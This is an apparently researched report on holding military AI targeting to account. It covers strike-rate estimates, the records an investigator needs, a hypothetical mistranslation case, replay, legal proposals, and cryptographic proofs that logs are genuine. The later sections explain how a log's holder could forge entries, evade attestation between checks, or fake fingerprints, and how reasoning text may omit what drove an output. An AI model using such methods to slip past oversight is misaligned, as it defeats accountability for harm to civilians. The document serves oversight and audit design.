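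As far as we know, Maven made no mistake here. It correctly detected a vehicle, which people then judged to be hostile. Maven may still have been decisive, if the van would otherwise have passed unnoticed. It may also have made no difference, because ground troops were only about 340 metres up the road and might have seen the van seconds later. An investigator would want to know exactly when Maven detected the vehicle, and to confirm that it was Barakat's van, since US forces had fought combatants at the same intersection moments before.

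Until this year, any researcher sorting US strikes by whether they involved AI would have put Barisha in the wrong group. Errors like this tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are, so a study could miss a real effect of AI, good or bad.

The reviewers noted repeatedly that images from NPR, Airwars and local media lacked metadata, the information in an original file about when and where the picture was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars researcher, explains that most social media services remove it. Airwars had found no such objection in 93 earlier requests for information from the military, or in its review of 1,300 other assessments. If the military always insisted on metadata, it would accept fewer claims, and the official death count would fall even if strikes killed just as many people.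 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates altogether in 2025, so there is no current official figure for Somalia to compare with Airwars' count.

### Targets per day

The speed at which a military finds targets is another clue for outsiders. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. With a new AI-based system, generally thought to be The Gospel, it produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. In Iran, Central Command hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign.

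If we know how many people prepared the targets, we can estimate the average amount of work on each:

minutes per target = people × hours × 60 / targets

The staffing figures in the table are assumptions. The figures of 20 and 2,000 people come from the comparison between the Army's Maven exercises and the 2003 Iraq war.

| Targets | Assumed staff and time | Work per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with The Gospel | 20 people for 12 hours | 2.4 hours |
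| 1,000 in Iran | 20 people at work for 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 in Iran | 2,000 people at work for 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 1,000 in Iran | 20 people for 12 hours a day over the previous 30 days | 7.2 hours |

The Israeli rate suggests automation. At the old pace Mimran described, producing 100 targets a day could take 2,000 people. But the military could also have hired more analysts or accepted weaker evidence. A wartime rate will also look high beside a peacetime one.

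The figure of 1,000 Iranian targets is weaker evidence of AI's role than it looks. Each target received between half an hour and two days of work, depending on the assumptions, and most of that work may have been finished years earlier, when the US compiled its lists of fixed targets. Manson told Hendrix that the 1,000 targets need not be due to AI.

Strike counts from later days could be more informative, because planners eventually run out of prepared targets. Klare cites a White House figure of 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that many targets would have been on the move and might not have been chosen beforehand. An investigator should ask how many of the 13,000 were new, since somebody had to find those during the war.

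We know Maven contributed in Ukraine because officers have said so. Kraus writes that in 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass 70 possible targets to the Ukrainians on some days, and 267 on the busiest. One officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept.") is better evidence of hasty review than any daily total.

Staff can handle targets at a high rate without rushing their review. Cukor said staff spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis. If that is right, software that removed the rest of the work by putting all the data on one map would let the same staff handle 33 times as many targets, without using an AI model or spending less time analysing each one.

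## The operator's logs and how to reconstruct a case from them

The military's own logs might show what people did about a particular building, which an average amount of work per target can't. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. After a strike, an investigator also has to follow the model's output into a target file and find out how the people who approved the attack interpreted it.

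### What a useful log contains

A bare usage log might read "account 4471, language model, 08:15, 2,300 tokens", which shows little more than that somebody used the model that morning. Many logs hold more. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that they often contain enough to replay a decision, by running the same model on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. To judge that, an investigator would also need to know whether the right data was available and whether anyone had grounds to override the system.

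The table lists the records an investigator would want. The numbers refer to the five questions about an operation: whether the AI tool was available (1), whether it was used (2), for what task (3), whether its output entered the target file (4) and whether that output affected the decision (5).

| Record | Question | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| User account and time | 1, 2 | Any way to tie a request to a unit, or to show that it came before the nomination |
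| Full prompt and standing instructions | 3 | What the analyst asked the model to do |
| Documents retrieved, in order | 3 | The source of a mistake, and any evidence that the search ranked too low |
| Model version and settings | 1 | The exact tool, and the chance to run it again |
| Output | 4 | Anything to compare the target file with |
| The analyst's edits | 4, 5 | The line between the model's words and the analyst's |
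| Link from output to target file | 4 | Certainty, since only a similarity in wording remains |
| Dates of the underlying data | 5 | Whether reviewers could have known that it was old |
| Warnings shown, and the response | 5 | The difference between overriding a warning and never seeing it |
| Reviewers, and what they opened | 5 | Whether anyone checked the source or only read the summary |
| Approval, with the file as it then stood | 5 | What the commander had in front of them |

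The prompt record should hold everything sent to the model, not just what the analyst typed. When an analyst types "anything on rocket parts this week?", the software may send the model several thousand words, including the integrator's instructions, the earlier conversation and dozens of transcripts.

The log needs a copy of each retrieved document, not just a link, because the document may change. If a linguist corrects a bad translation a month after the strike, anyone who then follows the link will find the corrected text, and the error in the model's summary will look like a fabrication, though the model copied it from the earlier version.

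Some military tools now work as agents, which carry out several steps on their own after one request. If one question sets off 30 searches, an investigator who has only the question and the final answer can't tell which search caused a mistake in the answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of agents also log each tool the agent calls, the plans it rejects and how retrieved information influences its decisions.

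All this is easy to store. If each request takes up 55 kilobytes of text and a unit makes 10,000 requests a day, the log grows by about 200 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Recordings take more space, but 100,000 five-minute calls at 32 kilobits per second come to only 120 gigabytes. Security is a better objection than storage, because a complete log would put a unit's sources, suspects and plans in one place, where a spy could steal them all at once. It would also preserve the private calls of people who turned out to have nothing to do with the war. Both risks are reasons to restrict access to the log, and perhaps to encrypt it and require two people to open it.

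### From the strike back to the recording

In the invented workshop case, a translation model translated the word for pipes as "launch tubes". Suppose the man made the call on Monday evening and the strike came at 16:05 on Tuesday. An investigator with complete, unaltered logs would start from the strike and work backwards, because nobody could pick out the one translation that mattered from the thousands the unit made that week.

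The target number in the mission order leads to the electronic target folder. Staff may have added to the folder since the strike, so the investigator asks for the version that the commander approved at 13:30. That version contains a satellite image of a long vehicle under a roof and an unsourced sentence about a delivery of launch tubes. According to the folder's history, one analyst nominated the workshop at 08:40 and pasted in the sentence three minutes later.

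The investigator then searches the language model's log for entries from that analyst's account. At 08:15 the analyst asked for a summary of the week's intercepts about rocket parts. The output contains the same sentence, except that it says the man was "apparently" expecting launch tubes. The analyst deleted "apparently", which made the file the commander read less cautious than the model's text.

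The log also lists the 60 transcripts the search software retrieved. The workshop call is third on the list, and its English text mentions launch tubes, so the summary repeated its source correctly. The man's later call about a blocked drain is fortieth. The viewing record shows that the analyst opened none of the transcripts.

The translation log, which may belong to another agency, shows the Arabic transcript beside the English one. The Arabic has a word that can mean pipes or tubes, and nothing that corresponds to "launch". This suggests a mistake in translation, but a machine produced the Arabic transcript, so the investigator asks two Arabic-speaking linguists to listen to the recording. The investigator doesn't tell them about the strike, because people who know that the building was harmless may be more inclined to hear "pipes". If both hear the same word as the transcript, the mistake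 arose in translation. If they disagree, the recording was unclear, and the unit should not have relied on one reading of it.

After reaching the recording, the investigator has to look for every other product that used the same translation. The translation may have raised the man's score in a system like Lavender or appeared in another agency's report, where it would have looked like separate evidence.

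An investigator can answer the first four questions from these records. They also provide some evidence on the fifth, mostly through timing. If the analyst first opened the satellite image at 08:22, the summary probably drew attention to the workshop. If the analyst had already been studying the image on Monday afternoon, hours before the call, the suspicion had another source.

The investigator could also test the file on other officers who don't know how the case ended. Suppose 20 of them see the original file and 18 approve the strike, while another 20 see the same file without the call and 5 approve. The call was then very persuasive to officers in general, but the commander who made the decision might still have approved the strike on the photograph alone.

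### Where the trail breaks

Most real cases would be harder to reconstruct. When an analyst copies a sentence from one program to another, the computer usually transfers the words without recording where they came from. An investigator can search the AI tool's outputs for the same sentence, and a match of ten or more consecutive words is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the search fails if the analyst rewrote the sentence. Software can prevent this problem by attaching a source label to copied text, as long as the receiving program keeps the label.

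Spoken advice leaves no text to search. If a colleague had told the analyst that "the system has something on that workshop", the target folder might list only the photograph. Interviews are then the only way to find out, and they work best within days, before people have read about the strike and worked out what they should have known.

Records in different tools may also be unconnected, as they were at Minab, where an analyst's 2019 note about the school was in a tool with no link to the target database. Even when all the records survive, one system may identify a building by a target number, another by its coordinates and a third by the phone number of a man who works there. An investigator then has to match the records by place and time, and a clock that is five minutes off can make a search appear to have come after the nomination when it came before.

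*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that where several agents work together, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them should keep the records coherent across organisations. For Maven, that would presumably mean Palantir or the Pentagon office that runs the programme. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues for one recoverable record linking the user's request, the retrieved data, the human approval and the final action. It notes that rules for vehicle software already require such traceability, and predicts that other fields will probably get a similar rule only after an incident.

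Finally, somebody may delete the records before anyone asks for them. A unit that keeps prompts for 90 days will have none left if a family's complaint takes a year to reach the right office. Maven's part in the strike on the van at Barisha became public more than six years after the strike. A sensible rule would require the military to keep the records behind every target file for as long as it keeps the file, and to stop all deletion as soon as anyone alleges civilian harm.

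A long chain is fragile even when each record is fairly safe. The workshop case depends on six: the approved folder, its history, the model's log, the retrieved transcripts, the translation log and the recording. If each has a 90 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that all six survive is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

or about one in two. In practice the losses would tend to come together, because a single deletion rule may cover several of the records.

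### Replay, and why the same input can give a different answer

Replay can test whether a logged output is plausible and whether the mistake would happen again. It requires the archived weights, the software that ran them, the settings and the exact inputs. A newer version of the same model can't be substituted, because it may translate the word correctly, and the investigator would then wrongly doubt the log.

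The settings matter because a language model doesn't simply produce a word. It gives every possible next word a score s, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(s/T) / Σ exp(s/T)

The sum runs over all the possible words, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks a word at random according to these probabilities. Suppose only two translations are possible, "pipes" with a score of 2 and "launch tubes" with a score of 1.

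| Temperature | Chance of "launch tubes" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% |

At the temperature of 1 that the unit used, the mistake would have happened in more than a quarter of runs. An investigator who assumed a temperature of 0.2 would wrongly conclude that it was extremely rare.

Even if operators set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the word with the highest score, two runs of the same prompt can differ. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result slightly. In the arithmetic most programs use, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. A busy server processes several people's prompts together, and the number of prompts in the group can change the order of the additions. When two words have almost the same score, this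 can change which one the software picks. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may then differ too.

So an investigator shouldn't run the model once and treat a mismatch as proof that somebody falsified the log. It is better to run it many times and count. If "launch tubes" appears in 54 of 200 runs, the estimated rate is 27 percent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 200) ≈ 0.06

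or 6 percentage points. If it never appears in 200 runs, the true rate is probably below 1.5 percent (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). That still doesn't make the logged output impossible. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 calls would happen about 100 times in 100,000 calls.

These runs measure how often the model would get this one recording wrong. To learn how often it makes this mistake in general, the investigator needs other calls that contain the same word, with a linguist's translation of each. If the model writes "launch tubes" in 40 of 50 such calls, the military should recheck every target file that depends on that word. If it does so in only 1 of 50, something particular to the workshop call, such as noise or a nearby word, probably caused the error.

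Changing one input at a time is often more useful than repeating the original. The investigator could correct "launch tubes" to "pipes" in the transcript, leave the other 59 transcripts alone and rerun the summary 100 times with each version. If the workshop appears in 97 summaries with the mistake and 4 without it, the mistranslation very likely brought the workshop to the analyst's attention.

Replay also requires a saved copy of the model. A military that removes a model from its systems without archiving a copy may lose its own ability to replay requests. This is an inference from how replay works, and there is no public evidence that it has happened. To replay a request to Claude after the Pentagon's removal order, someone would have to put Anthropic's copy of the weights, the military's prompts, and Palantir's software and the search index as they were on the day of the request on a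 classified machine. Without the search index, an investigator could still replay the summary if the log contained the full prompt, but couldn't check why the search ranked the blocked-drain call so low.

### Asking the model to explain itself

The model's weights are static, so they hold no record of Tuesday morning. If an investigator prompts a working copy to explain why it mentioned the workshop, it will generate a new answer. That answer will almost certainly be sensible, perhaps that the call referred to launch tubes and a night-time delivery. Even if the investigator supplies the original conversation, the model produces a likely explanation from the text, much as an outsider would.

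Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the log should keep that text. It is better evidence than a later explanation because the model wrote it before answering and based the answer partly on it. But part of the prompt can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. An integrator's standing instruction to "list any mention of weapons first" might push the workshop to the top of the summary while the written reasoning discusses only the strength of the intelligence. An investigator can test this by deleting the instruction and running the model again. If the workshop stays at the top, the instruction probably made little difference.

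### What US rules require

The US military has general rules on AI but no published law that lists what a targeting log must contain. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that extending it to mission planning would be a "big change". Software that only suggests targets therefore falls largely outside the directive.

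According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, section 1533 of the enacted defence act for fiscal year 2026 sets up a team to write mandatory assessment and oversight requirements for the AI models the department uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that many of the act's other AI provisions aim to speed up adoption. Assessing a model before use is valuable, but it doesn't record what the model does afterwards.

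The department's rules for buying software have a similar gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested them on an imaginary programme called "Targeting AI" and rated their coverage of cybersecurity and traceability as partial. The rules require continuous security work, but they set no specific duties to protect the integrity of training data, secure model files or vet other companies' models. After a targeting failure, the programme's staff might be unable to tell whether the cause was a hacked program, corrupted data, a compromised model or an untrustworthy component.

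Congress considered several stronger proposals in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate committee's draft of the next defence act. The House Armed Services Committee's text is the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. In the U.S. Senate, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June, and Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on 8 June.

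| Proposal | Systems covered | Records required |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee draft | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Target selection data and logic, plus a central store of data on failures and near misses |
| House committee draft | AI intended to support, recommend or materially influence decisions on force, including target development | "Appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability", for the Pentagon to write |
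| Gillibrand's bill | AI that supports lethal targeting, among other uses | Logs and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review" |
| Schiff's bill | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions |

Schiff's bill is the most specific about people because it requires records of what operators did, detailed enough for a review after an attack. But it covers only weapon systems, and the translation model in the workshop case was not part of a weapon. The House wording is broader, but it depends on what a system is "intended" to do. An agency could argue that it bought a translation service for general use and never intended it to influence strikes. Gillibrand's bill would probably cover the translation, because its definition of high-consequence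 uses includes intelligence support to lethal targeting. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that the logging was in place before anyone used the system in operations. None of the four provisions specifies how many years the military must keep the records.

Another part of the House draft could help with replay by creating a register of the version history of AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms. It also aims to put new models on those platforms within 30 days of their public release, so the versions would probably change more often. An investigator could use the register to find out which version was running on a given day, but the draft doesn't require anyone to archive the old weights.

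None of these proposals was law in early December. Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills went to committee. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), it reported its version of the defence act on 16 June and the House passed its own on 22 July. The committee's leaders released a negotiated text on 8 December. Negotiators may have changed or dropped the wording in either committee's draft.

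### Rules elsewhere

Britain's main rule is the UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which has applied across the armed forces and the ministry since November 2024. Its stated aims include assuring Parliament and the public that the ministry adopts AI safely and responsibly. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that related guidance for industry calls for "model cards" and "system cards", standard documents that describe a model or a whole system and its risks. They give teams an auditable record of which models they have. An investigator could learn from a card that a translation model was weak on a certain dialect, but not what the model wrote on a particular night.

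NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI include "Explainability and Traceability". NATO (2023) announced that a review board would turn the principles into concrete checks through a certification standard, due by the end of that year. The board's published plan requires the alliance's own staff to comply with the standard "once issued" and has project owners assess themselves periodically. The principle and the self-assessments do not amount to a duty to keep prompts. Member states, which own most of the weapons and target files, may choose whether to use the board's tools.

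Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 similarly sets out principles but does not yet define an operational standard, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The article argues that commanders are responsible for AI recommendations they "cannot fully audit" and may have 90 seconds to decide.

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes. Even for civilian systems, the logging duty doesn't start until 2 December 2027, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), and the technical standard that should define the logs was still a draft in August 2026. According to the paper, the law leaves the details to the standard, while the official request for the standard refers back to the law. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*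 (2026) reports more generally that civilian rules and standards agree that records need times, identities, the context of the decision and protection against alteration, but that none specifies a complete format.

One article of the EU law is worth copying. After a serious incident, the company that supplies a system must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. A military version of the rule could have let them fix the software for the next strike, as long as they first saved a complete copy of the version in use on 28 February.

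### Evidence of what militaries actually keep

Written duties are weak evidence of practice, and official progress reports add little. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports the British defence ministry's statement that each of its major organisations has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The appointments show that somebody has the job of checking compliance, but not that anyone could trace an AI-assisted decision to its source.

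The cases are more revealing, but their evidence is mixed. Central Command said it couldn't tell whether AI had helped with the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and Israeli reports to senior commanders reportedly did not mark which findings came from an algorithm. But the Minab investigators may well have recovered Maven's list for that day, though they could also have learned of its recommendation from interviews. Manson's account of the detection at Barisha may likewise rest on someone's memory.

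A military could test its records with a drill. An inspector would choose 20 past strikes at random, including some that nobody had complained about, and ask staff to trace each one back to the original recordings and images within a week. If they traced all 20, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 14 percent. The inspector could publish the number of failures without naming any targets.

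## Technical proof that logs are genuine and complete

Staff who have a week to find the records behind 20 old strikes could also use that time to alter them. In the workshop case, the analyst deleted the word "apparently" before pasting the model's sentence into the target folder. If someone later deletes the same word from the model's log, the two texts will match, and an investigator will blame the model for the false certainty. An outsider needs a way to detect such a change without trusting the people who hold the log.

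### Hash chains

A hash function turns any file into a short number called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest whether the file is one word or a whole film. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest.

In a hash chain, the logging software links the entries together:

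1. It writes entry 1 and calculates its digest.
2. It puts that digest into entry 2 and calculates the digest of the whole entry.
3. It puts the new digest into entry 3, and so on.

If H is the hash function, the digest of entry i is

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the sentence with "apparently" is in entry 500. If a forger deletes the word, the entry's digest changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 501. The forger can correct that copy, but this changes entry 501's digest, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 502. To hide the deletion, the forger has to recalculate every entry up to the end of the log.

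An ordinary computer can quickly recompute the digests for even a million entries, so a chain gives little protection against forgery by the people who run the log. It becomes useful when somebody outside has a copy of the last digest, because a forged chain ends in a different digest. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for the logs of AI agents, notes that Amazon provides digests for its cloud customers' logs, but anyone who relies on them has to trust Amazon, so they don't help in a dispute with Amazon. An investigator would likewise have to trust a military that keeps the only copy of its own digests.

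### Merkle trees and published digests

To check entry 500 of a million-entry log against the last digest of a chain, an auditor also needs every later entry, and a military won't hand over almost a million secret prompts to prove that one is genuine. A Merkle tree solves this. The software calculates the digest of each entry, joins the digests in pairs and calculates the digest of each pair. It repeats the last two steps on the results until only one digest, the root, remains. A million entries take 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

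To prove that entry 500 belongs to the log, the military gives the auditor the entry and 20 digests, which cover the entry next to it, the neighbouring pair, the neighbouring group of four, and so on up the tree. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root. The digests take up 640 bytes. They don't reveal the other entries, as long as the software adds random characters to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry and test the guess against its digest.

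The proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. It also describes a second kind of proof, used in public logs of website certificates, which shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. If an auditor and a court compared roots, this would stop a military from giving them different versions of a log.

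The military can publish the root without disclosing anything, since it is only a string of 64 letters and digits. Suppose the unit in the workshop case sends its root to a newspaper every midnight. Tuesday's root covers the log entries for the strike at 16:05 that day, so if anyone deletes "apparently" from the log on Wednesday, it will no longer match that root. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces this kind of timestamping to a 1991 paper by Haber and Stornetta.

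A published root shows the latest time someone could have written an entry, but not the earliest. With one root a day, the unit would have almost eight hours after the strike to invent a search dated 08:15 that morning. If it published a root every hour, that search would have to be in the 09:00 root, seven hours before anyone knew the strike would go wrong.

A digest cannot reveal that the software never wrote an entry. If a unit turns off the log for 20 minutes or types in a false entry at the time, the chain, the tree and the root will all pass the auditor's checks.

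### Attestation

Some processors can show an auditor which program was running, and therefore whether it was one that logs every request. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a digest of the software it loads, called a measurement. It puts the measurement into a report and signs the report with a secret key inside the chip. This is attestation. The auditor then checks three things:

1. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's own key, so the report comes from a genuine chip.
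2. The measurement matches software that the auditor has inspected, including the part that writes the log.
3. The report contains a random number that the auditor has just sent, so it isn't a copy of an old report.

AI servers need two such reports because the main processor hands most of the calculation to graphics chips (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the auditor's side has validated the reports. If the approved software can't answer a prompt without logging it, a unit that wants to hide a request has to start the machine with different software, which has a different measurement. But the unit could do this between two of the auditor's checks and then restart the approved version.

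A supplier could prevent this by encrypting the model's weights and giving the key only to a server with the right measurement. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes similar tools, which make encrypted data readable only on servers verified as trustworthy. But the supplier could then withhold the key, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic partly because it feared losing access to a model during an operation. If the military ran the key server itself, the auditor would have to trust that server instead.

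The auditor must also trust the chip maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, says this means trusting that AMD put no back door in the chip, keeps its root keys secure, issues genuine certificates, and has no exploitable flaws in its signing firmware. A foreign investigator might reasonably doubt that an American company would refuse its own government's request for a key. The guide also warns that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct, so software with a bug that drops every hundredth log entry would still have a valid measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence becomes less reliable as the list of approved software goes out of date.

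The customer's ownership of the machine is probably a bigger problem. Cloud customers typically use this technology to keep their data from the company that runs the servers, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that its designers had software attacks in mind. In a military investigation, the party being investigated owns the hardware, keeps it in a guarded building and employs engineers who can open it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that attestation reports don't reveal where a machine is, and that chip makers exclude some physical attacks from their guarantees.

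More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop in May 2026. According to its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), attestation from hardware inside an adversary's data centre is probably not enough on its own against a state. Current versions are also typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Sealed enclosures that record any attempt to open them would help protect against physical attacks.

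### Recomputing the output

An auditor can also test the log's contents by replaying logged prompts on the stated model. This is easy if the same input always gives the same output. *EigenAI* (2026) achieves this with tight control of the hardware and software, while *LLM-42* (2026) generates text in the ordinary way, checks it, and redoes any part that fails the check. Most servers use neither method. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model chose the most likely word at each step.

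Karvonen and colleagues' own method removes most of the variation by reusing the random numbers. Software generates these from a starting number called a seed, so an auditor who finds the seed in the log can recreate them. For each possible word, the software takes the model's score s, adds a random number g multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the word with the highest total:

total = s + T × g

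The table applies this to the workshop call, at a temperature of 1 and with invented random numbers.

| Word | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pipes | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| launch tubes | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The software picks "launch tubes" with this seed. An auditor who didn't have the seed could learn only that the model makes this mistake in about 27 percent of runs. If someone had changed the log to "pipes", that word's total would be 0.6 below the highest. The auditor would know that the logged word was false if rounding differences between machines that run the model correctly never exceeded 0.05.

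In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. The auditor adds up the shortfalls of the tokens that didn't match to judge whether the stated model produced the text. From 300 tokens, the method could tell almost perfectly whether someone had substituted a compressed copy of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one of the models, the basic version could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when false alarms were limited to 1 percent and several types of GPU were allowed. Checking text takes less time than generating it, because a model typically processes finished text 3 to 10 times faster than it writes new text, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

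The method is better at detecting a substituted model than an edited word. If 2 percent of tokens differ even in an unaltered log, a 300-token summary will contain about six differences, and one more from an edit would stand out only if its shortfall was large. A published root protects better against a small edit such as deleting the word "apparently".

The server can also store a fingerprint, a few numbers calculated from the model's internal values as it works. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected the 4-bit copy from two tokens. An older fingerprint, *TOPLOC*, produced no false positives or negatives in its developers' tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it failed to detect small changes such as rounded weights. But a forger can write any text, run it through the genuine model and store the resulting fingerprints, which will match perfectly even though the model never wrote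 the text.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that an auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed to recompute an output. Anthropic would not give an outsider Claude's weights, and the military would not hand over the prompt. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a digest. The server then writes out the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and produces a file that lets an auditor check them at random points. A false calculation would almost certainly fail this check.

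Until recently, cryptographically proving inference was far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, using a 2024 system. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a 400-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another new system, which takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model.

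| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply |

According to Solberg, FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. If the model had ended its summary with "the caller may have meant ordinary pipes", the unit could remove that sentence before an investigator saw it and still have a valid proof.

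A military can now afford Sable's proofs. A proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents in rented computing, so a unit that makes 10,000 requests of that length a day would spend $640 a day. Eleven GPUs running around the clock could generate the proofs. They would take up 1.4 terabytes a day, but an auditor can check each one in 19 seconds.

Sable's other limits are more serious. Its proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, so the unit would have to use that version in its actual work. That version's most likely next word matches the original's in 86 percent of positions. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of them. At 10,000 requests a day, that would take two days. This is harmless for a model that anyone can download, but it rules out using Sable with Claude, whose weights are private.

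Proving only a random sample of the calculation takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI* does this for the 7-billion-parameter model, taking 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation and about 12 to verify it. Song's system leaves the model and its servers unchanged, but at its default settings a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent makes the proof take 6.6 times as much computation. This kind of check is reasonable for catching a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, but it would not protect against a change to the one word that turned a workshop into a target.

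Even a perfect proof for the workshop call would establish only that the translation model really did write "launch tubes".

### Sampling entries and counting tokens

An auditor can't read a million entries but can learn a lot from a random sample. If 1 percent of the entries are improper, the chance that a sample of 299 includes at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

or 95 percent. The size of the log hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. The auditor should pick the entry numbers only after the military has published the root, since otherwise staff could clean up the chosen entries first. The auditor must also be able to recognise an improper entry, which may take an Arabic speaker.

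If 0.1 percent of log entries are improper, an auditor must check a random sample of 2,995 entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one improper entry. If only one entry in a million is improper, a random sample of 299 has a 0.03 percent chance of including it. Sampling can therefore help an auditor judge a unit's general conduct, but it is of little use for investigating a single strike.

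Neither the sample nor the root can reveal requests that never entered the log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check called compute accounting, which compares the work an operator declared with the most its machines could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how this could rule out undeclared work. If the declared work adds up to the machines' full capacity, they had no time for anything else.

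Suppose a server that handles 2,000 tokens a second was busy for ten hours. It processed

2,000 × 10 × 3,600 = 72 million tokens

If the logs show only 60 million of the expected 72 million tokens, a sixth of the total is unexplained. The unit may have hidden some requests, or the server may have been slower than its specification. At 1,667 tokens a second, the server would process 60 million tokens in ten hours, and nothing would be missing from the logs. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives a similar example from training, where chips may do 50 percent more calculation than the operator declares because they repeat some steps to save memory.

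The auditor therefore has to measure the server's speed on similar work. If the measurement is accurate to within 5 percent, the true total is between 68.4 and 75.6 million tokens, and at least 8.4 million are unexplained. But a log of 70 million tokens would look complete even if the unit had left out 2 million, which is enough for about 870 requests of 2,300 tokens each. The check would also miss smaller omissions, such as a five-minute phone call.

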